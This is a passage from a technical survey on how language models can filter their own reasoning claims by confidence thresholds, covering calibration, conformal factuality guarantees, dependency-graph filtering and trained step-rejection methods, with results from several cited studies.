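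The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong step does compared with a missing one, which is hard to know. The averages from Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that a wrong step does about eight times as much harm as missing steps, which would put the threshold near 0.9. For Ministral 3B the ratio is about four, which gives 0.8. These are only rough guides, partly because the researchers sometimes deleted several steps at once.

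The rule also assumes that misjudging a given claim always does the same amount of harm, but in a chain of reasoning the harm can vary. If the filter has already discarded one essential claim, discarding another may do no further harm. Rejecting a claim also does less harm if the model can easily recalculate it than if the model can't replace it. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that a separate threshold for each case can handle such differences, but for reasoning claims someone would first have to estimate how much the answer depends on each one.

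### Why poor calibration breaks the rule

The formula treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the claim is true. Suppose only 60% of claims with this score are true. The filter still keeps them because 0.9 is above the 0.8 threshold. The average loss is then 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 per claim, compared with 0.6 if the filter discarded them. Scores that only rank claims well are therefore not enough, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out for such decisions in general.

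Models that score their own work often err in this way. In Theron's tests, models' average stated confidence at their first wrong step was at least 95%, so a threshold of 0.8 would have caught few of those steps. *Verification Mirage* also reports that self-checks err mainly by accepting wrong answers. On its medical-image questions, the odds of a model misjudging an answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Those checks covered whole answers rather than individual claims, but a claim filter with the same bias would need a much higher threshold than the formula gives.

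One remedy is to skip the formula and choose the threshold by trial. This involves labelling a set of claims as true or false, adding up the errors at every possible threshold, weighted by how serious each type of error is, and using the threshold with the lowest total. The method needs no calibration, although a small set of labelled claims may give an unreliable threshold.

The other remedy is to recalibrate the scores, but that corrects only averages. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that calibrated scores can still be wrong about individual cases. If the claims scored 0.85 are an equal mix of calculations, which are right 95% of the time, and dates, which are right 75% of the time, then 85% of them are true and the score is calibrated. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would still keep them all, though it should discard the dates.

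Calibration also depends on how common false claims are. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then used where positives are four times as common. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the threshold should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. For a claim filter in this situation, the threshold would return to 0.5 if keeping a false claim were four times as serious as discarding a true one. The same model can therefore need different thresholds for different sets of problems.

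### SelfCheck's threshold curves

Miao and colleagues measured the effect of raising the threshold applied to SelfCheck's scores. These scores rate whole solutions, so the results show how a threshold affects which solutions are trusted, not which claims within them are kept. GPT-3.5 both wrote and checked the solutions.

| Problems | Correct among accepted, lowest threshold | Correct among accepted, highest threshold |
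|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | 59.4% | 82.2% |
| MATH (competitions) | 34.6% | 50.8% |

The higher thresholds also rejected more correct solutions. Miao and colleagues suggest accepting this loss when trusting a wrong solution is riskier than rejecting a correct one.

Applied to these gains, the odds formula implies that the highest threshold accepted correct solutions about 3.2 times as often as wrong ones on MathQA, 2.0 times as often on MATH and 1.6 times as often on GSM8K. The gain was larger on MATH than on GSM8K, but MATH started with so many wrong solutions that nearly half of the accepted ones were still wrong.

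SelfCheck's threshold also has an upper limit. Once it accepts only solutions with the maximum score of 1, in which every step passed its check, removing more errors requires better checks.

### Fixed cut-offs

The same threshold can have very different effects on different models, which complicates the simplest policy of using one everywhere. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removed every self-judgement with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. For the open model OLMo, only 14% of the judgements on mathematics remained, because many of its probabilities were near 0.5. Qwen models' probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore change far more of OLMo's decisions than Qwen's.

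When scores are that polarised, the exact threshold may hardly matter. *When to Rethink* (2026) describes a model trained to score its own answers to questions about images. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable across a range of thresholds, and 0.5 was the best on all five benchmarks.

An advantage of a fixed cut-off is that it can reject more when the reasoning is worse. *VERDICT* (2026) uses consensus-based scores to filter candidate reasoning steps about images. It rejected every candidate for 2.3% of the steps on a benchmark where the model was strong, and for 13.4% on one where the model hallucinated more. Turning off rejection lowered accuracy by only 0.26 and 0.97 points respectively. On the first benchmark, no longer picking the best of the accepted candidates lowered accuracy by 1.92 points, so choosing well among them mattered more than where the cut-off was set.

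### Target rates

A designer can choose a target rejection rate instead of a fixed score. For example, to limit false rejections, the designer can score a set of solutions known to be correct and set the threshold so that it rejects at most 5% of them. With some further assumptions, thresholds set from labelled examples can have statistical guarantees.

This works only if the scores are fine-grained enough. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) set thresholds from 100 correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A model judged each whole solution 16 times, and the score was the number of votes to reject it. At least two correct solutions scored 16, so meeting the 5% target with the procedure's safety margin meant rejecting only solutions that scored above 16. No solution could score that high, so the filter accepted all 58 wrong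 solutions in the test.

The researchers then had the model propose specific errors and vote 16 times on whether each one was real. With the same target, this method rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones. The target was reasonable both times, but only the second score separated wrong solutions from correct ones well enough to make meeting it useful.

Another way is to keep a fixed share of the candidates for each question. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, had open reasoning models write up to 512 chains per problem, ranked the chains by the models' own token probabilities, and chose the answer by a vote among only the top chains. This method doesn't need a cut-off that suits every model and question, because it compares each chain only with others for the same problem. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of chains up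 to 512 on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Model and competition | Plain majority vote | Top 90% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 77.9% |

As selection became stricter, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy kept rising, while Qwen3-8B's fell on the same problems. Qwen3-32B improved only up to a certain level of strictness. Across 20 combinations of model and competition, keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 8. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.69 points to a gain of 9.38, with an average gain of 1.22. Keeping the top 90% was much less risky but raised accuracy by only 0.17 points on average.

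Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare problems where the most confident chains agree on a wrong answer. A threshold set to keep a fixed share of chains can't prevent this, since it keeps the top tenth even when every chain is wrong. For the same reason, a filter that always discards the lowest-scoring 10% of claims would discard true claims from a chain with no false ones.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger checker

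A filter can also use two cut-offs. It keeps the high-scoring claims, discards the low-scoring ones, and passes those in the middle to a more accurate check that uses more compute.

*ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) used this idea to speed up reasoning. A draft model with 1.5 billion parameters writes several steps ahead, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family writes its own version of each step. The draft model then judges whether the two versions mean the same thing. If it gives its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise the large model makes the comparison. If the verdict is that the versions don't match, the system drops the draft from that step on. If none of the drafted steps passes, the large model writes the next step.

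They tested different cut-offs on mathematics, science and programming problems:

| Who judges the steps | Average accuracy | Speed relative to the large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model only | 60.9% | 2.17× |
| Large model if confidence is below 0.8 | 72.6% | 1.83× |
| Large model if confidence is below 0.9 | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| Large model if confidence is below 0.95 | 81.7% | 1.56× |
| Large model only | 81.8% | 1.42× |

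The large model alone reached 82.0% accuracy. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced accuracy by almost nine points and increased speed only slightly, while raising it to 0.95 brought almost no improvement. Someone who tested only 0.9 and 0.95 would have concluded that the cut-off hardly matters.

Sending doubtful steps onwards also worked better than raising the cut-off for accepting them. Liu and He compared ConfSpec with SpecReason, an earlier system in which the large model rates each drafted step and accepts it if the rating meets a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 7 to 9 increased average accuracy from 64.8% to 76.5%, but made SpecReason slightly slower than the large model alone.

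ConfSpec is only indirect evidence about self-scored claims. The draft model judges whether its step matches a better model's step, which is easier than judging whether the step is true without a reference. Even so, it was overconfident. On 500 competition problems, verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9 agreed with the large model's verdict only 81% of the time, although Liu and He describe the small models as well calibrated. Their tests showed that the 0.9 cut-off worked, even though it did not correspond to 90% reliability.

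If no stronger model is available, the filter could still send claims in the middle band to a slower check by the same model, such as redoing the step several times, but this would miss errors that the model repeats.

### Does stricter selection always pick better reasoning?

Everything so far assumes that claims with higher scores are more likely to be true, all the way up the scale. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on whole chains. Nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each wrote 16 chains per problem on six benchmarks. The researchers scored each chain by the average probability of its least likely tokens, kept the most confident chains for each benchmark, and had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of them for consistency, flow, usefulness and factual accuracy. If higher scores indicate better reasoning, these ratings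 should rise as fewer, more confident chains are kept.

| Model | Quality, top 50% | Quality, top 10% | Correct answers, top 50% | Correct answers, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 85.7 | 88.5 | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 63.1 | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 76.9 | 73.8 | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 | 80.8% | 79.3% |
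| Gemma 7B | 40.1 | 26.3 | 24.7% | 15.1% |

Quality rose for six of the nine models and fell for Qwen2.5-Math, Phi-4-Reasoning and Gemma. Gemma's most confident chains were also much less likely to reach the right answer. This is the case where f is greater than t, so filtering increases the share of errors, and every rise in the threshold increases it further.

Phi-4-Reasoning's confident chains were about as accurate as the rest, but many solved the problem in a few lines and then repeated phrases such as "I'll produce final answer" for thousands of characters. Repeated words are easy to predict, so the repetition raised the confidence score. The quality ratings fell because the judge penalised the repetition, not because the mathematics was wrong. A filter that judged each claim separately might avoid this problem, but even then, if it used token probabilities, it could give its highest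 scores to the text with the least content.

The table also pools chains from different problems, which can make the confidence scores look better than they are. Pathak and colleagues therefore compared each model's most confident chain with a random chain for the same problem. The confident chain was better on average for only four of the nine models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 3.3 points worse on the 100-point scale, even though keeping fewer of the pooled chains had improved that model's results. For Phi-4-Reasoning it was 13.4 points worse.

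GPT-4o-mini's ratings are imperfect, since they came within one point of human ratings on a five-point scale only 78% of the time. But the drops in correct answers for Gemma and Qwen2.5-Math don't depend on those ratings. It therefore makes sense to test the scores on labelled claims before raising a threshold, to check that the highest-scoring claims are the most accurate for the particular model and kind of problem.

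## Can a threshold guarantee that the surviving claims are correct?

Labelled claims can be used both to test a score and to set a threshold that comes with a guarantee, for example that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this method, called conformal filtering, for text written by language models. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to limit how often new predictions will be wrong. The scores can come from any method and don't have to be calibrated.

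### How to set the threshold

The method needs a set of calibration examples, which are questions like the ones the system will face later. For each question, a model writes an answer, splits it into claims and scores them. People then label every claim as true or false. The threshold comes from the scores and labels as follows:

1. For each example, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim. If an example has no false claims, its threshold is the lowest possible score.
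2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. Use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of examples, α is the accepted error level, and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose an answer contains two true claims, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims, scored 0.7 and 0.4. The lowest threshold that removes both false claims is just above 0.7, and it also removes the true claim scored 0.6.

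With 19 examples and an error level of 10%, the filter uses the 18th smallest threshold, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest thresholds were 0.81, 0.86 and 0.97 (invented numbers), the filter would use 0.86, which would have removed every false claim from 18 of the 19 examples.

The 90% comes from treating a new question as a 20th example. Its answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown because nobody has labelled its claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted from lowest to highest. The filter removes every false claim if the new threshold takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Otherwise, at least one false claim gets through.

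The argument assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. This assumption can fail if later questions differ from the calibration examples. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that, if there are no ties, the chance of an answer with no false claims lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Nine examples are too few for an error level of 5%. The formula gives 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine thresholds. Even the highest of the nine is too low, because a new example has a one in ten chance of needing a higher one. The only way to reach 95% is to set the threshold above every possible score and delete every claim, since an empty answer contains nothing false. An error level of 5% needs at least 19 examples, and 1% needs at least 99. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest that any example needs, so one false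 claim with a very high score can cause most of the true ones to be deleted.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole answers, so it is much stricter than a guarantee that 90% of the remaining claims are true. If each filtered answer kept ten claims and errors were independent, about 99% of the claims would have to be true for 90% of the answers to contain no errors.

The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't give a 90% chance that any particular answer is correct. An answer about a very obscure topic may be far less reliable. The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration examples. With 19 examples and a 10% error level, about one calibration set in twelve gives a threshold that leaves fewer than 80% of new answers free of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing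 it on the other. Their results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Larger calibration sets would reduce this variation.

The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, even if they are random. But with random scores, false claims would often score highest, so the threshold would have to be high enough to remove nearly every claim. A model that judges its claims more accurately can keep more of its answer.

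Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on self-scored claims. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and scored them, and the researchers labelled the claims in 50 answers from each of three question sets. The best method scored each claim by its agreement with five newly generated answers and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without false claims from about 25% to 80% and removed about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it achieved a similar gain while removing only about a tenth.

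One MATH problem was to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 worked out that the first and last terms equal i, but it gave the middle term as i instead of −i and answered 3i. The filter removed the false claim and the final answer, leaving i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which was correct but did not finish the problem.

### Guarantees for groups of questions

A 90% average can hide large differences between types of questions. Suppose easy and hard questions are equally common, and 98% of answers to the easy ones are free of errors but only 82% of answers to the hard ones are. The filter meets its target, but people who ask hard questions get much less protection than they expect.

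*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tested a single threshold on 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouped by how many views each person's Wikipedia page received. Filtering was substantially less reliable for less-viewed people, who probably appear less often in the model's training data. A biography counted as a success if it kept no more than three false claims, because the scores were too weak for a stricter limit to leave much text.

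Their solution is to let the threshold depend on features of the question. They use quantile regression, which can estimate, for example, the 90th percentile of the safe thresholds for questions with particular features. If the features are membership of certain groups, the method guarantees

P(no false claim is kept, given that the question belongs to group G) = 1 − α

for every group G chosen in advance. With groups that don't overlap, this is much like calibrating the filter separately for each one, and the method also works when groups overlap. On the biographies, it met the target at every level of popularity by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

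This approach can't protect a group that nobody has defined, and small groups may have too few examples to support a strict error level. Without strong assumptions about the data, extending the guarantee to every individual question would force the filter to delete almost every claim.

Cherian and colleagues also let the error level vary. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter with a fixed 90% guarantee deleted nearly all of the answer. Their method kept almost the whole answer but lowered the stated probability that it contained no false claims to 63%. That is little reassurance on a medical question, but because these probabilities are calibrated, an answer with a 63% guarantee is more informative than an empty one.

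One test of the method used medical questions, with 2,354 examples for calibration and 500 for testing in each of 100 random splits. The method kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, with stated probabilities between 50% and 85%. With the error level fixed at 10%, a learned combination of four scores kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement between samples alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by checking it against a reference answer, and language models had written some of the references. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with those labels, which may be wrong.

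A guarantee of no false claims can also be stricter than necessary, because it counts an answer with thirty true claims and one false one as a failure, just like an answer with thirty false claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the average share of false claims among those kept. However, a higher threshold can increase this share. For example, if a filter keeps three true claims and one false one, and a higher threshold removes one of the true claims, the false share rises from a quarter to a third.

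Their method starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it as long as the average share of false claims stays within the limit, counting the new answer as entirely false to be safe. With 19 examples and a limit of 10%, the shares of false claims in the 19 filtered answers can add up to at most 1, because adding 1 for the new answer and dividing by 20 gives 10%. The guarantee includes an extra error term, which grows if the threshold depends heavily on any one example. On the medical data from Cherian and colleagues, the share of false claims stayed within every limit tested, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

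This target may suit a list of facts better. In a chain of reasoning, a single false claim can ruin the answer, so it makes more sense to aim for no false claims.

### When one claim depends on another

Deleting claims from a chain of reasoning can leave later claims without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to find p + q, given that the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line. The table shows the claims in GPT-4's solution and what two filters did with them. One filter treated each claim separately, and the other accounted for the links between claims.

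| Claim | Relies on | Separate filtering | Filtering with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | – | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | – | Deleted | Kept |
| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 | Kept | Kept |
| 4. So p = 8 | 3 | Deleted | Deleted |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | – | Kept | Kept |
| 6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 | Kept | Kept |
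| 7. So q = −16.5 (false) | 6 | Deleted | Deleted |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5 (false) | 4, 7 | Deleted | Deleted |

GPT-4 failed to subtract 5 in claim 7. The right values are q = −21.5 and p + q = −13.5. Both filters removed the two false claims, so both outputs pass the test that Mohri and Hashimoto used. But separate filtering also removed claim 2 and kept claim 3, which sets "these" equal even though only one of the expressions it refers to remains. The other filter also removed a true claim, p = 8, but none of the remaining claims depends on it.

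Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which they call coherent factuality. Each claim must follow from the problem, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. The accepted background depends on the task. For example, a person solving a problem can normally assume that the square root of 2 is irrational, unless the problem is to prove it.

### Filtering a graph of claims

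Applying this standard requires a record of which claims rely on which. In the main experiments, GPT-4o read each solution and drew a graph with arrows to each claim from the claims it relies on. The prompt called for these links even when the reasoning was wrong, so the graph shows how claims depend on each other but not which ones are false.

The filter uses risk scores, where a high number means a claim is more likely to be false. It works like this:

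1. Give each claim a risk score based on how few of five fresh solutions support it.
2. For each possible risk limit, select the claims at or below the limit.
3. Go through the selected claims in logical order and remove any that rely, directly or indirectly, on a claim that is missing.
4. For each calibration example, find the highest limit that is safe, meaning that the claims left at this limit and at every lower one are correct and properly supported.
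5. Sort these limits from highest to lowest and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 19 examples and an error level of 10%, this again gives the 18th position, which is the second-lowest limit.

Suppose claim 2 in the line problem has a risk of 0.6 and the limit is 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The filter removes claim 2, along with claims 3 and 4, which depend on it. A single bad score can therefore remove a whole branch of correct reasoning. To make this less likely, Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested a score that averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it. If that median is 0.2, the risk of claim 2 falls to 0.4 and the filter keeps it.

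As before, their theorem guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that the filtered solution is correct and properly supported. This holds even if the graphs are wrong, provided the examples are exchangeable and the labels are correct. If a bad graph leaves unsupported claims in a calibration example, annotators will mark the result as a failure, which makes the threshold stricter.

The upper bound, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), does require the graphs to meet two conditions for any set of claims that includes everything its members rely on. If the set can be put in a valid order, every order the graph allows must be valid. If it can't, adding more claims must never make a valid order possible. The bound also assumes that every original solution contains an error.

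*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice. This doesn't affect the theorem's lower bound, but it is a reasonable worry about labelling shortcuts. Judging every possible set of surviving claims takes a lot of work, so annotators can instead judge each claim once, assuming that everything it relies on in the graph is true. An error in the graph can then cause an error in the labels. Rubin-Toles and colleagues set thresholds using these simpler labels and compared the results with direct human judgements of the surviving sets, and the guarantee held on MATH.

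The quality of the graphs depended on the model. All ten of the GPT-4o graphs checked met the conditions for the upper bound, compared with four of ten from Llama-3.1-70B. However, GPT-4o had difficulty with longer solutions that contained many claims, where missing support matters most.

### Results on mathematics problems

In the main test on MATH, GPT-4 wrote the solutions and supplied the agreement scores for its own claims, so the results apply directly to self-scoring. GPT-4o generated the graphs, people labelled the claims, and the calibration set contained 50 examples.

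The method reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Filtering each claim separately fell short of its targets under the stricter standard, as one would expect, since it doesn't check for missing support. Deleting the unsupported claims afterwards fixed this but made the filter stricter than the target required. A simpler graph, in which each claim relies on all the earlier ones, kept fewer claims at most error levels.

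An output can keep most of its claims and still lack the correct final answer. At the 10% error level, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained it, the same share as with separate filtering.

Missing support also made solutions harder to check. When GPT-4o looked for errors in the filtered solutions, it misjudged 19% of those from the graph method and 37% of those from separate filtering. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, which suggests that a true claim can look wrong when its support has been removed.

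In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the problem again, with the filtered solution as a starting point, and asked it to finish the solution. They counted the completed solution as correct only if all the new claims and reasoning were right.

| Error level of the filter | Original solutions with errors | Completed after separate filtering | Completed after graph filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
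| 5% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 28% | 18.8% | 14% |

The model got a second attempt after both kinds of filtering, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain why the graph method did better. Its advantage was largest at the strictest filtering level, probably because filtering claims separately leaves more gaps in the argument as it deletes more claims, and the model then has to build on an incomplete argument.

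This experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that filtering self-scored claims can improve a model's answers, but the evidence is limited. The paper gives no separate sample size for the experiment. If it used 50 problems, the drop from 28% to 10% is a drop from 14 faulty solutions to 5. A control that removed the same number of claims from the starter work at random would show how much of the gain came from the scores.

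### Stopping before the error

In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from filtering finished solutions. They applied the graph method to Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to 500 GSM8K problems at an 80% confidence level, then had the model answer again. About 12% of the wrong answers became right, but 70% of the right answers became wrong.

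Model size may explain much of the difference from the GPT-4 result. When Aravindan and Kejriwal deleted steps from solutions, small models lost accuracy while larger ones filled in the missing steps, so an 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to reconstruct what the filter removes. The two experiments also measured correctness differently. Wang and colleagues compared answers with a reference produced by random rounds of rethinking, so their percentages may not match accuracy against an answer key.

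Their alternative is to apply the threshold while the model is still reasoning. After each new claim, a small, separately trained network combines the uncertainty scores of all the claims so far into one number for the whole chain. The system adds a fixed penalty for every claim, large enough that the total can only rise as the chain grows. When the total crosses a calibrated limit, the system stops and returns the chain without the last claim. The total can't later fall back below the limit, so the same ranking argument as before gives the guarantee.

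In the same test with Llama, stopping early corrected 43% of the wrong answers and turned 16% of the right ones wrong. Tests on two other small models also favoured stopping early, but each used only 50 questions.

Stopping early discards many claims, because everything after the stopping point is lost. At a 10% error level, the system kept 35% of the claims on MATH and 27% on GSM8K. These figures are far below the 80% that Rubin-Toles and colleagues reported, but the results aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues calibrated only on solutions that contained a false claim. This gives a stricter limit than including fully correct solutions would.

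They also offer the opposite guarantee, that with probability 1 − α the system will keep every true claim. At α = 0.1, this left only about 0.5 false claims per solution on average. This guarantee suits a model that can ignore an occasional false claim but can't replace a missing true one.

### Better scores for strict guarantees

As models improve, a moderate guarantee may need no filter. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026), GPT-5-mini attempted 202 MATH problems, and two annotators found no errors in 81% of the solutions. Accepting every solution would therefore meet an error level of 19%. Filtering matters only at stricter levels, where it also loses the most true claims. With agreement scores, the graph method had to delete up to 60% of the true claims to meet error levels below 10%.

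For example, the filter deleted all 12 claims in one solution, even though every claim was correct. The solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. GPT-5-mini rarely used this approach in its other attempts, so key steps had no support from the fresh samples.

Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a simple scorer on 30 features, including agreement, position in the solution, links to other claims and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether a claim fits with the claims it relies on. It kept 9 of the 12 claims. At a 3% error level, it kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem, against 0.73 with agreement scores. The average solution had 7.3 claims, so the filter still removed most of the reasoning. At error levels of 2% and below, it rejected everything because the calibration sets contained too few solutions with errors.

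The scorer was trained to keep as many true claims as possible after the whole filtering procedure. A standard classifier, trained on the same features to tell true claims from false ones, kept almost no claims at strict levels. This makes sense because the threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claims in the hardest examples. A score can rank most claims correctly, and so have a high AUROC, but if it rates a few false claims very highly, the filter still has to delete nearly everything.

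Two of the learned scorer's most influential features were a claim's position and how well it connected to other claims, neither of which measures whether the claim is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may do worse on arguments that are well organised but wrong. Recalibrating on such arguments would restore the guarantee, but would probably mean deleting more claims.

### Questions that need several searches

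Multi-hop questions require a system to combine facts from several documents, often by using the results of one search to plan the next. For example, to find out who directed the film that won a certain prize, the system first has to find the film. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied conformal filtering to answers that Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini wrote after up to three rounds of searching. They used 60 questions from each of three sets, half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

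Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and question set. The share was 89% to 91% with a 90% target and 96% to 97% with a 95% target. These figures count empty answers as successes.

| Model and question set | Claims kept, 90% target | Claims kept, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 41.1% | 14.9% |
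| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 19.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 60.3% | 31.1% |

The small calibration sets explain part of the loss at the 95% target. With 30 examples, the filter has to use the highest threshold that any one example requires, so a single false claim with a high confidence score sets the threshold for every new answer.

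A separate program, not the models, scored each claim by how closely it matched the documents and how closely the documents matched the question. However, each model labelled the claims in its own answers as supported or unsupported, using the documents and a reference answer. If a model wrongly labels some of its false claims as supported, the calibration will set the threshold too low, and the test will not reveal the problem because it relies on the same labels.

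Rehman and Yeh also filtered each claim separately, so, as in the line problem, the filter can remove a claim that a later search relied on. For example, an answer could lose the claim that identifies the film but keep the one that names its director.

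## Can a model be trained to reject its own bad steps?

Conformal filtering works with any scores, but it must delete most of the reasoning when the scores are weak. Training might produce better scores. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, by Xiong, Liu and colleagues, introduces Self-Step Rejection (SSR). The model writes one step at a time, a small trained addition to the same model scores each step, and the system discards low-scoring steps before later reasoning can build on them.

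The addition is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the network processes text. The original weights stay frozen. The system switches the adapter off while the model writes and on while the model scores. To score a step, the model reads the problem, the accepted prefix, the new step and a fixed marker. As with P(True), the score is based on next-token probabilities. It equals the probability of "+" divided by the combined probability of "+" and "−".

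If the score reaches the threshold, the step joins the prefix. Otherwise, the model writes another step from the same prefix. The system allows eight attempts at each position and 12 rejections per solution. If all eight attempts fail, it keeps the highest-scoring one. Once the rejections run out, it accepts every later step.

This is close to self-scoring because the writer and the scorer share all the original weights, though the scorer has had special training. A step here can run to 2,048 tokens, which is enough for dozens of claims.

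### Recoverability

The adapter learns from a step's effect on recoverability rather than learning whether the step is true. Recoverability is the probability that the frozen model, continuing from a given prefix, will reach the correct final answer. The researchers estimate it by having the model finish the solution several times. If 12 of 16 continuations end in the right answer, the estimate is 0.75.

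A false step does little to lower the chance of a correct solution if the model will notice and fix it, and a true step may bring the model no closer to one. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, give the example of a model that restates the problem or lists its constraints without finding a strategy. They used two separately trained scorers, one for whether a step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 61.8% with the first scorer, 62.4% with the second and 63.1% with both, so the two kinds of score seem to overlap a good deal.

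In one of SSR's examples, Qwen3-14B had to count the ways to fill the first three rows of a sudoku. The adapter rejected a step in which the model inferred that the numbers in each column of a 3 × 3 block must differ, and continued to treat the block as a kind of Latin square. This inference is true, because all nine numbers in a block differ, but it didn't help. The researchers call it incorrect. Later the adapter rejected a step in which the model set up a matching problem but never reached a count. With both steps replaced, the model found the right answer.

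Recoverability also depends on which model continues the solution. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures it for each model separately by revealing a quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution and checking how often the model can finish it. SSR likewise trains a separate adapter for each model.

### Labelling the first clear drop

The obvious way to label a step is to compare recoverability before and after it, but most changes are too small to measure. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, yet no single step caused a drop that the researchers could distinguish from noise. The average change was about −0.05. To detect a difference of δ between two success rates near μ, with an 80% chance of finding it, the number of continuations needed from each prefix is roughly

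n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²

With μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,600 continuations before the step and another 1,600 after it. With 16 at each end, the researchers could resolve only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes, depending on the model. But the same formula gives only about eight continuations for the total drop of 0.70. SSR therefore compares each prefix with the start of the problem:

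1. Estimate the model's chance of success from the problem alone, and set a barrier 30% below it. In the example, the barrier is 0.7 × 0.891, or about 0.62.
2. After each step, run 8 continuations, and increase this to 12 and then 16 if the estimate is too close to the barrier.
3. Label the step "accept" if the estimate is clearly above the barrier. If it is still unclear after 16 continuations, leave the step out of the training data.
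4. Label the first step that is clearly below the barrier "reject", and stop.

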